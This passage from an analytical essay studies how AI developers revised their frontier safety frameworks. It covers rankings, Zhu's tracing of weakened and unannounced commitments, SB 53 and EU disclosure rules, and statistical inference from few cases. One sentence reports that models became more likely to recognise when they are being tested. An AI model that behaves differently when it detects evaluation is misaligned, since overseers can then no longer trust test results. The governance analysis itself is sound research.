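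The result also depends on the edition. The table compares SaferAI's ranking with the framework grades in three editions, starting with the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition. Developers with the same letter grade each get the average of their ranks.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Rho | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ | 0.87 | 0.20 |
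| Winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Summer 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | 0.90 | 0.083 |

The Winter 2025 edition is closer in time to SaferAI's assessment than the Summer 2026 edition, but its correlation with that assessment is much lower. This is largely because three developers tied on C+ and two on D+. The unpublished averages behind those grades could put the five developers in several orders. Depending on the order, rho would be between 0.1 and 0.9.

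SaferAI's ranking is also uncertain, because only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI and Meta from DeepMind. If either pair could have swapped places, rho for the Summer 2026 edition could be 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0.

Even these figures overstate the independent agreement between the two groups, because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. If SaferAI's researchers had overlooked a commitment, the panel might never have seen it, and both would have marked the company down. Both groups also knew which company had written each framework, so a company's reputation could have influenced both in the same direction.

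The two groups also graded different texts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published new versions by the Summer 2026 edition, and the panel considered Anthropic's compliance framework, which SaferAI had left out. OpenAI's framework had not changed. The rho of 0.9 therefore doesn't measure how closely the raters agreed about the same wording. The revisions could have hidden disagreements or created new ones.

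If SaferAI had given zero to each of the four companies without frameworks, including them would raise rho to about 0.95 across the nine companies and lower the p-value to below 0.001. But most of this apparent improvement would come from both groups ranking those four companies last, which takes no skill in reading frameworks.

A more informative comparison would use one version of each framework and raters who had not seen SaferAI's evidence. The raters could start by scoring Meta's and DeepMind's frameworks on each of the four dimensions separately. If their scores resembled SaferAI's but they still preferred DeepMind overall, the weights would explain the disagreement. If the scores differed, the next step would be to compare the passages each group relied on.

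## Tracking commitments from one version to the next

Comparing a framework with its earlier version avoids many of the problems that make companies hard to rank. Suppose Microsoft uses the word "appropriate" in ten commitments and Nvidia uses it in two. If two coders disagree about whether the word is vague, they will also disagree about how the companies compare. But if Microsoft keeps the word in the same ten commitments when it revises its framework, neither coder will record a change. House style, document length and the coder's opinion of the company mostly cancel out in the same way.

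Someone comparing versions also has a narrower question to answer than SaferAI's raters, who had to place a passage on a scale with seven scores. They only have to decide whether a promise is looser than the one it replaced.

The method measures only change, so it does not account for how vague a framework was at the start. A framework that was always vague will show no decline, while one that started out precise has more room to decline. The five developers with only one labelled version cannot be included.

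### SaferAI's list of weakened commitments

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its assessment, so Stelling and colleagues listed commitments that had become weaker.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may also provide" vetted outsiders with unredacted versions of its publications. It had also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "may notify".

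The DeepMind list covers the changes from version 2.0 to version 3.0. Version 3.0 removed the "2x" from the research threshold, no longer requires DeepMind to update the safety cases, and no longer names the three councils. Version 2.0 set out what DeepMind's monitoring would draw on after a model's release, such as attempted misuse and further test results, but version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring". DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one definition, and added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

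Stelling and colleagues name the criteria on which each change lowered the company's score, but they don't say by how much. Two of DeepMind's changes lowered the score on the same criterion, so the number of changes listed doesn't reliably indicate how many points were lost. They caution that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or may drop a commitment because it was badly designed.

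A list of weakened commitments can't show whether a framework became weaker overall, because it leaves out whatever became stronger. Zhu later coded the same two revisions in full and found 34 existing commitments that had been weakened or dropped and 17 that had been strengthened. SaferAI was right that the revisions mainly weakened existing commitments, but a third of the changes to those commitments made them stronger.

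### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu worked with version pairs, meaning two consecutive versions of the same developer's framework. The seven developers with more than one labelled version have 19 such pairs, and Zhu traced 12 of them. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions with a redline, a copy of the new text in which the company marked every edit. The remaining two are Anthropic's change from version 2.0 to 2.1 and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0.

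For each pair, the coder starts with a list of the commitments in the earlier version and looks in the later version for the passage that covers the same matter as each one. A commitment still counts as the same one if the developer has renumbered it, moved it to another section or reworded it. The coder then searches the later version for commitments that have no predecessor. The coder gives every row one of six outcomes.

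| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Retained | No material change |
| Strengthened | More demanding in at least one respect, and less demanding in none |
| Weakened | Less demanding in at least one respect, even if more demanding in another |
| Removed | No counterpart in the later version |
| Relocated | Survives only in a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations |
| Added | No predecessor in the earlier version |

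A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, actor, binding force, disclosure or consequence. Rewording alone doesn't count.

Besides coding only the verbs, Zhu considered and rejected two other methods. Counting every edit would have given a corrected cross-reference the same weight as a deleted safeguard. Scoring both versions on a rubric such as SaferAI's would have missed any change to a commitment that the rubric doesn't cover.

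The procedure produced 710 rows, of which 536 are commitments from an earlier version and almost all the rest are additions. Zhu calls the rows "commitment instances" because one promise can appear several times. For example, a promise that xAI kept through all four of its revisions would take up four rows.

Matching is the step most likely to go wrong. If a coder misses the reworded version of a commitment, one change is counted as a removal and an addition. For example, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a model had 4x or more in Effective Compute, or six months of other improvements had accumulated. This commitment was first coded as removed in version 3.0. Zhu later matched it to a promise to issue a risk report every three to six months and changed the code to "weakened". The match is debatable. The new interval is still at most six months, but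 the trigger based on computing power is gone, and a commitment that gets weaker in any respect counts as weakened.

### Did the developer announce the change?

Zhu mainly asks how much a reader could learn about a revision from the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post. For every material change, the coder judges whether someone who had read only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

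| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Announced | Meta's changelog gives the old and new responses to a high-risk model: "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". |
| Partially announced | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence". The interval had gone from six months to twelve. |
| Silent | OpenAI reduced a promise of access for outside researchers and governments to an optional clause. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentions this. |
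| No changelog | xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. If M is the number of material changes in a version pair, P the number that the developer partially announced and S the number that are silent, then

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M.

A partial announcement counts as silence in the strict rate but not in the lenient rate. The difference between the two rates, P / M, is the share of changes for which the developer raised the subject without explaining what had happened to the commitment.

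Across the eight pairs for which the developer published an account, there were 392 material changes. Developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and didn't mention 118. The share of changes left unannounced is 252/392, or 64%, if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate), and 118/392, or 30%, if they don't (the lenient rate).

| Version pair | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
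|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
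| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 Feb 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, Feb to Aug 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

xAI has no rate because it published nothing to compare with its changes. This is logical, but it means that the least communicative developer doesn't affect the average. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

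The strict rate is also less strict than its name suggests. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise that in certain circumstances "we will delete model weights". Anthropic said in its blog post that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", but didn't mention deletion. Zhu coded the removal as announced because the post described the kind of commitment that was changing and the direction of the change. The rate would be higher if the rule required the developer to identify the individual promise.

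### Long explanations and complete lists

Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining itself properly, because it published extensive reasons for giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. But Zhu counts 58 of the 86 material changes in the same revision as silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one, even though Anthropic's account runs to more than 14,000 words. For instance, Anthropic didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

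The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic explained its most controversial decision at length but did not list everything else it had changed. Readers would have been well informed about the pause, but they would have had to compare the two versions to learn about that list of capabilities.

Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words. Zhu compares Microsoft, which listed six items for 21 changes and had a strict rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which listed 12 items for 42 changes and had a rate of 57%. But both companies listed two items for every seven changes, so they were equally thorough by that measure. Across all eight pairs, the strict rate's correlation with items per change is only −0.13. The difference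 between the two companies' rates is more likely due to the content of the items.

A redline should solve the problem, and Anthropic now links one beside each version from 3.1 to 3.4. Zhu gives these revisions a silent rate of zero without tracing each one, because a redline shows every edit. As a test, Zhu traced the change from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. On the strict reading, two of the five would have counted as silent if Anthropic had published only its written summaries.

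However, Anthropic did not state the direction of those two changes in anything it published. Under the ordinary rule they would count as partially announced, and the strict rate for this redlined revision would be 40% instead of zero. Zero is closer to the truth because readers can usually work out the direction from the marked text, though they have to do some of the coder's work to get it.

### Most altered commitments became weaker

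Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. (The counts for the individual pairs add up to 307 because of one DeepMind commitment, but the percentage is the same.) Weakening was the more common direction in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions were DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and an xAI revision that altered only four existing commitments.

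Measured against all 536 earlier commitments, about 43% became weaker, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed materially the same.

Zhu's coding rules favour weakening in one respect, because they count a commitment that moves in both directions as weakened. Zhu flagged 54 of the 306 changes as mixed. Without them, the share of changes coded as weakening falls to 70%. If all 54 had counted as strengthening instead, the share would be 58% (177 of 306).

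The 75% also leaves out 173 added commitments. Removals count as weakening but additions don't count as strengthening, which seems lopsided. But among commitments that stayed in the framework, developers weakened 148 and strengthened 54 in the eight pairs with an account, so weakening still made up 73% of those changes.

Developers mostly loosened the existing promises they altered, but this doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because developers also added commitments. Meta weakened 11 commitments in its 2026 revision and added 57. Whether that made the framework stronger depends on what the 57 require, and Zhu's outcome codes don't distinguish major new duties from minor ones.

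### Which changes developers announced

On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Weakenings were silent at a higher rate in seven of the eight pairs with an account, all but Anthropic's first revision.

On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Of the 187 weakenings, 61 (33%) were silent, compared with 16 of the 54 strengthenings (30%). The difference is in the partial announcements, which mention the subject of a change without giving its direction. These make up 37% of the weakenings and 22% of the strengthenings. Microsoft's "adjusting" is typical, and DeepMind described its capability thresholds as "sharpened" in the revision that removed the "2x".

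Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The first, "structural secrecy", comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Specialists in a large organisation each see their own part and nobody sees the whole. This would leave gaps in a changelog, but the gaps shouldn't favour the company. The second is "decoupling", in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Zhu thinks decoupling fits better because weakenings are less visible, but stresses that intent can't be inferred from the figures.

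The lenient figures weaken that argument because they show silence to be about as common for strengthenings as for weakenings, which is what structural secrecy predicts. The 18-point gap on the strict reading also depends heavily on DeepMind. All 23 of its weakenings were silent, compared with 6 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent, a gap of about six percentage points.

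### Weaker and vaguer

Zhu did not code vagueness, so the 75% can't be read as the share of altered commitments that became vaguer. The two overlap, as when Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly". But many weakened commitments are no vaguer than before:

- Microsoft's twelve-month interval is as exact as the six-month one.
- Anthropic's promise to delete model weights has disappeared, which is an omission.
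- OpenAI's promise of outside access became optional, which is discretion.

Meta replaced "Do not release" with a rule that allows release with "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards are "sufficiently robust". The consequence is now weaker, because release is possible, and vaguer, because somebody has to judge the evidence.

A commitment can become vaguer and more demanding at the same time. If a developer replaces a promise to test for three named risks with a promise to test for "all serious risks", the promise covers more risks, but it is less clear which ones. The 173 new commitments would also considerably change the proportion of vague commitments in the frameworks if they were mostly exact or mostly vague.

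Zhu's material contains some evidence on vagueness. Developers made 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, and Zhu reports that numbers repeatedly disappeared from this category but doesn't say how often. The released coding sheet shows the earlier and later wording of each traced commitment side by side, so two coders could go through the 306 altered commitments and mark each element as exact, vague or absent in both versions. They could then count how many elements went from exact to vague, went from exact to absent, or became clearer. They should also code the additions and the unchanged commitments, since both belong in the vague share.

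### What re-coding changed

A Claude model did the first pass through all 710 rows. Zhu then decided 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 and changing one. This suggested an error rate of about 2%.

The check probably made the coding look more accurate than it was. The model's three repeat runs cast doubt on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined these, had new instances of the model code them blind, and reviewed the remaining disagreements. These steps changed 125 of the codes for whether the developer had announced a change, 43 outcome codes and 19 codes for whether a change was material. Some of the corrections reflect clearer rules rather than mistakes, because Zhu had by then settled how specific a mention must be to count. But the check probably also missed some mistakes, because a person who sees a code while checking it is likely to find it reasonable.

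| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strict silent rate | 67% | 64% |
| Lenient silent rate | 53% | 30% |
| Strict rate for narrative accounts | 74% | 70% |
| Strict rate for itemised accounts | 63% | 61% |
| Share of altered commitments weakened | 77% | 75% |
| Weakenings silent (strict) | 75% | 70% |
| Strengthenings silent (strict) | 50% | 52% |

The lenient rate fell from 53% under an earlier set of codes in the same study to 30% because 84 changes were recoded from silent to partially announced. An entry such as "refined our procedures" could count as mentioning a commitment or as too general to help, and the lenient rate depends on where the coder draws that line. Anyone quoting the 30% should also mention the earlier figure.

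The strict rate hardly moved, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the rate counts silent and partially announced changes alike. Moving 84 changes from one group to the other couldn't affect it. Most of the first round of corrections also went from silent to partially announced. Zhu mistakenly writes that these ran against the strict finding, when they could only have lowered the lenient rate. Eight other corrections went from announced to partially announced, which would have raised the strict rate.

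The evidence for a difference between narrative accounts, such as blog posts, and itemised changelogs was weak, and correcting a few dozen codes made it weaker. Zhu tested the difference by calculating the gap for each of the 56 ways of labelling three of the eight pairs as narrative. Before the re-coding, four of the 56 gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.071). Afterwards, seven did (p = 0.13).

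The finding about direction held up much better. The share of weakened commitments fell by only two points, and on the strict reading, weakenings still went unmentioned in blog posts more often than strengthenings. This makes sense because coders disagreed less about how a commitment had changed than about whether a blog post had mentioned the change.

### Can a study like this be called hand-coded?

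Language models did the first pass of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the codebook, settled every disagreement and had a hypothesis about the result.

According to the published counts, Zhu decided 244 rows individually, spot-checked 45 others and re-examined 249, which may include rows from the first two groups. A human therefore reviewed between 289 and 538 rows. For the other 172 to 421, Zhu accepted the model's first-pass code without an individual check.

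The study is therefore best described as machine coding with human adjudication. As in hand coding, each code follows a written rule and refers to a passage that anyone can read, but there is no evidence that a second person would assign the same codes. The models also come from Anthropic, whose framework is among those studied, which raises a concern about favouritism. Nothing in the results suggests it, and Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, but using coders from outside the company would remove the doubt.

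Two people could check this in a day or two by independently coding the fifty-row sample, which Zhu has released with its instructions. A harder and more useful test would be to have them find and match the commitments in two full versions of a framework without Zhu's list.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

The table compares the rules on revisions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with those in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

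| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is inadequate |
| Changes that need an account | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the account must contain | A justification | How and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Who receives the new text | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |

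Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed. Zhu argues that a general account would satisfy both sets of rules, and that they therefore require the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed without showing what changed. This argument is convincing for California but less certain for the EU, where a developer must describe "how" it updated the framework, and signatories to the Code are to interpret their duties in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could reasonably conclude that "adjusting the update cadence" is not enough.

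SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", and it applies the idea to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu applies it to individual commitments. Microsoft could argue that holding one discussion half as often doesn't materially modify a document with 40 commitments. A developer that makes several changes of that size and considers none of them material may publish no justification for any of them.

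In Europe the public may never see the account. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office receives the full text of every update, so it could track every signatory's commitments, including changes that outsiders can't see.

Legal minimums can also lead companies to weaken their commitments. Microsoft used to hold its discussion every six months, a voluntary standard, and said it moved to every twelve "to align with regulatory obligations". Both sets of rules require a review every twelve months, but neither would have stopped Microsoft from keeping the shorter interval.

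Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Developers would still decide which changes are material, and they could describe a weakening as a clarification. Zhu also warns that a company could comply in form only, by publishing a redline full of trivial edits without marking the changes that matter. The extra writing would be modest, however. Anthropic's largest revision would have needed 86 entries, which at 30 words each is less than a fifth of the length of the account it published.

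## What few cases can and cannot show

Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, and reported a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. It isn't obvious what this interval measures, because a confidence interval normally shows how far a random sample could differ from the population it came from. Zhu had no random sample, having coded every material change in the eight revisions that had an account and were traced in full.

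### Confidence intervals without a sample

One answer is to drop the interval. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, start from the formula for the standard error of an average,

√((1 − n/N) × s²/n),

where n is the size of the sample, N is the size of the population and s² is the variance within the sample. If the sample contains half the population, the factor 1 − n/N makes the standard error 29% smaller. If it contains the whole population, n equals N and the standard error is zero. On this view, developers left 252 of 392 changes unannounced and there is nothing to infer.

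The opposite answer treats the existing texts as one of many possible outcomes. In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) call a dataset an "apparent population" if it contains all the data that could be collected, even in principle. Zhu cites them to support reading the interval as describing the process that produced the revisions. If OpenAI revised its framework again from the same starting point and under the same pressures, but with different people in the meetings, it would probably announce a slightly different share of its changes. The interval describes how that share would vary across such repetitions.

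Statisticians have worked with imagined populations for more than a century. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) quotes a 1908 paper by "Student", who assumed a random sample from an indefinitely large population that "need not actually exist".

In *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, Western and Jackman (1994) explain the appeal of treating a complete dataset as a sample from an imagined population. Anyone who says that a complete dataset involves no uncertainty is in effect claiming that history could not have turned out differently. But Western and Jackman also find the imagined population highly speculative. A 90% interval covers the true value in 90% of repetitions, but nobody can repeat the revision of OpenAI's framework.

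Richard Berk later objected much more bluntly, writing with Freedman in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2001) that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They would require researchers to describe the social process behind their data and explain why it would produce the equivalent of a random sample. That would be hard for frameworks, because companies revise many commitments at once and can read what their competitors have written.

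Only claims that go beyond these 392 changes need an uncertainty interval, such as claims about how developers tend to behave or about their next revisions. For those claims, 59% to 69% is probably too narrow.

The interval also leaves out coding error, which affects both kinds of claim. When two other language models coded part of the data, the unannounced share was 52% and 55% under their codes, and 58% under Zhu's codes for the same units.

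### Clustering

The codes for 21 changes all depend on Microsoft's 291-word account of its 2026 revision. If the writer had listed every changed commitment, all 21 would have counted as announced. The 21 codes therefore contain much less information than 21 separate decisions would.

Changes from the same revision tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. To correct for this, the analyst divides the number of changes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as for intervals around alpha, but m is now the number of changes per version pair and ρ is the correlation between changes in the same pair. This divisor approximates what Hirschauer and colleagues call the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the sampling variance.

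The 392 changes come from eight pairs, an average of 49 each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 48 × 0.05 = 3.4, and the 392 changes carry about as much information as 392/3.4, or 115, independent ones. The interval around 64% then widens to about 55% to 72%.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the published counts allow a rough check. The differences between the eight pairs imply a correlation of about 0.02 on the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and about 0.07 on the lenient one, so 0.05 is a reasonable middle value. But eight pairs are too few to estimate the correlation well, and on the strict reading anything from 0 to about 0.13 would fit the data.

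| Correlation within a pair | Design effect | Effective number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 392 |
| 0.02 | 1.96 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 3.40 | 115 |
| 0.13 | 7.24 | 54 |
| 1 | 49.00 | 8 |

The pairs also differ in size, from 21 changes to 86, and allowing for that reduces the 115 to about 95.

Coding more finely would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.05 between changes in the same pair, eight pairs can never provide more information than 8/0.05, or 160, independent changes, even if the coder splits every commitment into ten. Only adding more revisions would raise that limit.

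Dependence can also be hard to notice. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who become more likely to report a violation after reporting one in a similar recent case. The true standard error was about 60% larger than the usual formula gave, although the correlation between one case and the next was only about 0.12. Similarly, a company's lawyers who have replaced one deadline with "promptly" may well do the same with the next.

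### Exact tests

A safer approach is to treat each version pair or developer as one case. With so few cases, the analyst can list every possible arrangement of the data and count how many are at least as extreme as the real one. This exact test doesn't rely on formulas that work only for large samples.

The smallest possible p-value depends on how the cases are divided into groups. For example, there are 56 ways to choose three of eight pairs. If the three pairs in one group have the three highest rates, only one of the 56 arrangements is that extreme, so the one-sided p-value is 1/56, or 0.018, which is the smallest this division allows.

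| Split of eight pairs | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 2 and 6 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0.125 |

A comparison of one pair with the other seven can therefore never be significant at the 5% level.

The sign test uses only the direction in which each developer moved. Seven developers have more than one labelled version. If each were equally likely to become vaguer or clearer, the probability that all seven would move the same way is 2/128, or 0.016, and the probability that at least six would is 16/128, or 0.125. A single exception is therefore enough to make a significant result inconclusive.

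One of Zhu's firmest findings is that developers weakened 75% of the existing commitments they altered, with an interval of 70% to 80%. The result is less certain when each developer counts as one case. Weakening was the more common direction at six of the seven developers, all but Meta, so the sign test gives p = 0.125. The finding accurately describes these seven companies, but it is weaker evidence that an eighth would behave the same way. Equal odds of strengthening and weakening may also be the wrong comparison, since, as Zhu notes, no theory predicts symmetrical revisions.

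The claim that companies are quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings loses more support when changes are grouped by pair or developer. Zhu reports p = 0.022 from a Fisher test that treats each change as an independent case, but warns elsewhere in the study that this kind of test overstates precision. Weakenings were announced less often than strengthenings in seven of eight pairs (two-sided p = 0.07). The pattern holds at five of six developers (p = 0.22), because Anthropic's two revisions combined show almost no difference (62% of weakenings and 64% of strengthenings were announced).

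A high p-value from so few cases is not evidence that nothing happened. Suppose a law gave each developer's framework an 80% chance of becoming vaguer. The sign test would detect this effect only if all seven frameworks became vaguer, which would happen just 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 20 developers, and only twelve have published a framework.

Western and Jackman recommend Bayesian methods for complete but small datasets, because the methods can combine the data with other knowledge and don't depend on imagined repetitions of the data collection. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed beforehand, and updates it with the data.

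Suppose six of seven developers have become vaguer. An analyst who started with no view about what share of developers a law would make vaguer would now be 96% sure that the share is more than half. An analyst whose earlier evidence was equivalent to nine developers becoming vaguer and nine becoming clearer would be only 84% sure. Because the conclusion depends this much on the prior, an analyst should report the result for at least one sceptical prior.

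### Did the law make frameworks vaguer?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers may have responded by writing vaguer promises. Nobody has yet measured vagueness before and after that date. The closest evidence is Zhu's comparison of revisions published on either side of it.

| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes unannounced (strict) | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
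| Material changes unannounced (lenient) | 23% | 35% |
| Version pairs with an account | 3 | 5 |
| Altered commitments weakened | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| All traced version pairs | 6 | 6 |

The share of unannounced changes rose by about seven percentage points, while the share of weakenings fell by about six. So developers became slightly less open about their changes, and the changes became slightly more favourable.

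Both differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight pairs "before", 11 give a rise in unannounced changes at least as large as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.20. Counting falls at least that large as well raises the p-value to 0.38.

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions with accounts both before and after the date. Anthropic's unannounced share rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The other four developers appear only before or only after it, so much of the overall difference could reflect which companies published in each period.

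Zhu accepts that so few pairs can't support a causal claim. But in the discussion, Zhu still argues for a stricter duty partly on the grounds that silence did not fall after the law took effect. Comparing three pairs with five can't support that point either, because it could easily miss a real improvement.

The cutoff date is also questionable. xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and Zhu counts it as "before", though the company may well have written it with the law in mind. Counting it as "after" instead changes the weakening shares only slightly, to 80% and 71%. But other developers could have prepared early too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

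### What else changed

Even complete data on every framework would leave the effect of the law uncertain. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that a causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and that researchers can observe only the first. No one can observe the framework that Microsoft would have published in February 2026 if California had passed no law.

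The models changed over the same period. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. A developer that no longer trusts its tests has a reason to replace an exact score with a general judgement, whatever the law requires.

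Competition is another possible cause, and some frameworks now mention it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development where necessary if it is ahead of its competitors, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The condition is vague because companies can disagree about what lead is significant, and it seems to come more from commercial pressure than from legal caution.

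Developers may also have moved exact commitments into companion documents, which would make a framework look vaguer even if the company had promised no less overall. This probably explains little of the weakening Zhu found. Only eight of the 306 altered commitments had moved to a companion document or a section of recommendations, and the share that weakened stays at 75% without them. These moves could matter more for vagueness if the commitments that moved were unusually exact.

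The law could also directly affect wording in a way unrelated to avoiding liability, because companies may copy its language. Zhu found that a passage in Anthropic's compliance framework follows SB 53 almost word for word. It promises a changelog and justifications within thirty days of any "material" update. The deadline is exact, but "material" is as vague here as it is in the statute. Coders should mark phrases taken from a law separately, because they are evidence of how legislators write as well as how companies write.

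### Designs that could show more

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for the California law. Comparing one company's two documents removes many of the differences between companies. If the two were also published close together, new capabilities and competition are less likely to explain a difference in wording. Anthropic published the latest versions of both in July 2026, sixteen days apart. OpenAI's are thirteen months apart, so that comparison would be better once the company finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

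For each of the ten topics that SB 53 requires, two coders could record whether each document's commitments are exact, vague or absent. If each of the four documents has about 60 commitments and each commitment takes five minutes to code, the two coders would need about 40 hours in total. That is a small amount of work, but a sign test on only two developers can't reach significance. Even if both developers' compliance documents were vaguer, the two-sided p-value would be 0.5. The comparison would be useful for showing which topics became vague.

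The voluntary policy also doesn't show exactly what the company would write without the law. Anthropic revised a threshold in the compliance framework to match version 3.4 of its policy, according to its changelog, so the two texts influence each other. If the compliance document turned out to be more exact, the law might have made the company write more clearly, or the company might have put its exact commitments there and loosened the policy.

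Blinding would address a different problem, which is that a coder who expects the law to make frameworks vaguer may be quicker to mark a 2026 passage as vague. Zhu, who settled the disputed codes, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the results are independent of the study's hypothesis.

An assistant could blind a new study by shuffling the earlier and later wordings of the 306 altered commitments and hiding dates, company names and references to laws. Preparing up to 612 passages would take about 30 hours at three minutes each. Two people would then need about 100 hours in total to code them, if each spent five minutes on a passage. Deleting a reference to SB 53 could remove part of the commitment, so the assistant would have to replace it with a neutral phrase.

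Fixing the rules in advance takes perhaps a week of work and reduces flexibility somewhat. The analyst publishes the codebook, the main measure, the test and the cut-off date before coding begins, and reports any later departure from them. The cut-off date alone can make a large difference. August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, would be an equally defensible choice. With that date, the unannounced share rises from 56% to 68%, a gap of 12 points instead of seven. An analyst who tried both dates could choose the one that gave the more striking result.

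Coding decisions can also easily change a p-value when there are only 56 arrangements. In Zhu's comparison of blog posts with itemised changelogs, the p-value rose from 0.071 to 0.23 after one round of corrections, then fell to a final 0.13.

The analyst should also calculate the result with different weights and with each developer left out in turn. Developers weakened 75% of altered commitments if every change counts equally, 69% if every version pair does, and 71% if every developer does. Leaving out one developer at a time gives between 67% (without Anthropic) and 78%. So whether most altered commitments became weaker doesn't depend on any one developer or method of averaging.

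The comparison before and after SB 53 is much less stable, though the overall figures alone don't show this. The seven-point rise in unannounced changes shrinks to five points if every pair counts equally and to two without Anthropic, but grows to 13 without DeepMind.

These calculations take an afternoon once the coding is done. Their main drawback is that the analyst may have to report a range from two to 13 points instead of a single number, which would be easier to publish.

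More revisions would help most, but they will take time to accumulate. SB 53 requires a review every year, though a company can review its framework without changing it. Meanwhile, an analyst could save every version, code each one under the same rules when it is published, and run the test only after a preset number of developers have revised their frameworks. Testing after each new revision and stopping at the first significant result would make a false positive much more likely.
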